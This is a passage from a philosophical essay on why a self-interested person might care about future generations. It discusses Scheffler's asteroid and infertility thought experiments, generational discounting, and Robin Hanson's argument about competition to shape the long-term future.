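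He also thinks that many of the things we do now would seem less worth doing. One of his examples is cancer research. A cure may be a long way off, and most of its value would lie in the people it saved over many years. Much of the work in science, political reform and construction also takes a long time to succeed, or has most of its value spread over many years, or both. A researcher who learned about the asteroid might stop seeing the point of going to the laboratory, though her own life would be no shorter.

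The asteroid kills people we love, which could explain much of the horror. To remove this complication, Scheffler takes a second case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which human beings have become infertile. Everyone now alive lives out a normal life, but nobody is born. He expects many people would still lose much of their enthusiasm for what they do. If he is right, their enthusiasm depends on people who don't exist yet, whom they will never meet.

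This argument gives a self-centred agent no stake in L if she cares only about how her life feels. If Ada's work would lose its point without later people, then her own life goes better if there are some, but it is her *belief* that people will carry on that keeps her cheerful at work on Thursday. She has the same belief under L and D, so she is still indifferent between them. If she wants her research to cure somebody, she has a reason to prefer L, but that goal was about events after her death from the beginning, and she has only come to notice it through the argument. Scheffler similarly points out that thinking about the asteroid wouldn't upset us unless we already cared about what it would destroy.

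It is also unclear how far into the future such concern extends. A cure for cancer might take a century to find and another to do most of its good. If the asteroid were due in ten thousand years, the researcher would probably go to work as usual. Scheffler assumes that human life will end eventually, and he doesn't treat that as a catastrophe for the things he values.

One could reply that our projects need the next generation, whose projects need the one after that, and so on, so our concern extends along the whole chain. But if a project were worthless unless a later generation had worthwhile projects of its own, the last generation's projects would be worthless, and so would every earlier generation's. The dependence must therefore be partial. If each generation's projects lose half their value when the next generation's fail, the tenth generation affects about a thousandth of the value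 of ours, as it did for a parent who gave half weight to each child's utility. This gives Ada a good reason to care about the next century or two if her projects depend on them, but it doesn't make the distant future dominate her choices.

### Competition to shape the future

In Overcoming Bias' *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, the economist Robin Hanson asks which goals will be common in the future. Species compete to make future organisms resemble them, and nations, religions and firms compete to make their future counterparts resemble them. After enough competition, we might expect the survivors to be good at shaping the future. Anyone who wants to influence it should then expect rivals with their own plans.

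If this were the whole story, there should be a great deal of long-term saving. Suppose investments return 5 per cent a year while the world economy grows by 2 per cent. A foundation that owned a millionth of the world's wealth and never spent anything would own about one three-thousandth of it after two centuries, and all of it in under five. (In practice its own savings would drive returns down long before then, if nobody had stolen or taxed the money first.) Financial returns have stayed well above growth for a long time, which suggests that few organisations are taking advantage of this. Hanson considers three explanations:

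- Genes still control culture, and they discount by a factor of about two per generation, as in Rogers's theory.
- People are bad at long-term planning. Eight per cent of the world's output goes into projects that cost more than a billion dollars each, and these usually finish late, go over budget and fail to repay their cost. Nations and religions have therefore learned not to trust people with such plans.
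- Cultures are still learning how to plan ahead. They have succeeded in a few areas, such as winning converts and teaching the young, but they haven't found a general method.

He leans towards the third. One reader objects to the first on the grounds that ageing explains most discounting. On this view, you give money to your daughter rather than save it for yourself because you will be old in thirty years, and that would be true even if she had all your genes. This is a fair criticism of the factor of two as a full explanation of why people don't save more. But Rogers did allow for ageing. In his model, it is the reason a mother gives her daughter anything.

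If the third explanation is right, organisations with very long plans may be rare now and common later. This is a prediction about who will have power, and Ada could accept it without changing what she wants. Suppose that ninety-nine people in a hundred spend everything on themselves and one invests for a distant legacy. In five hundred years, that person's successors may own nearly everything, and the world would be full of people who plan far ahead. But the other ninety-nine had no interest in that outcome, and they enjoyed their lives as they wanted to.

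The same distinction applies to evolutionary arguments for caring less about the future. If selection gave us a discount rate of 2 per cent, that explains why we are impatient, but it doesn't oblige Ada to be impatient, just as Hanson's prediction doesn't oblige her to be patient.

Competition can give Ada a reason to act if she already has a suitable goal. If she wants her family or her church to last, she should expect others to want the same for theirs, and plan accordingly. Competition can also make a long-range goal useful. Hanson suggests that people who work for the future as loyal members of a large group get more trust and support than people who stand apart from every group. Ada might enjoy that support while she is alive, so she has some reason to adopt the group's goals, or at least to act as if she had. But that reason lasts only while the support can still benefit her. If she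 is only pretending to be loyal, then in her last secret choice on Thursday she can believe everything Hanson says about the next thousand years and still choose D for the better supper.
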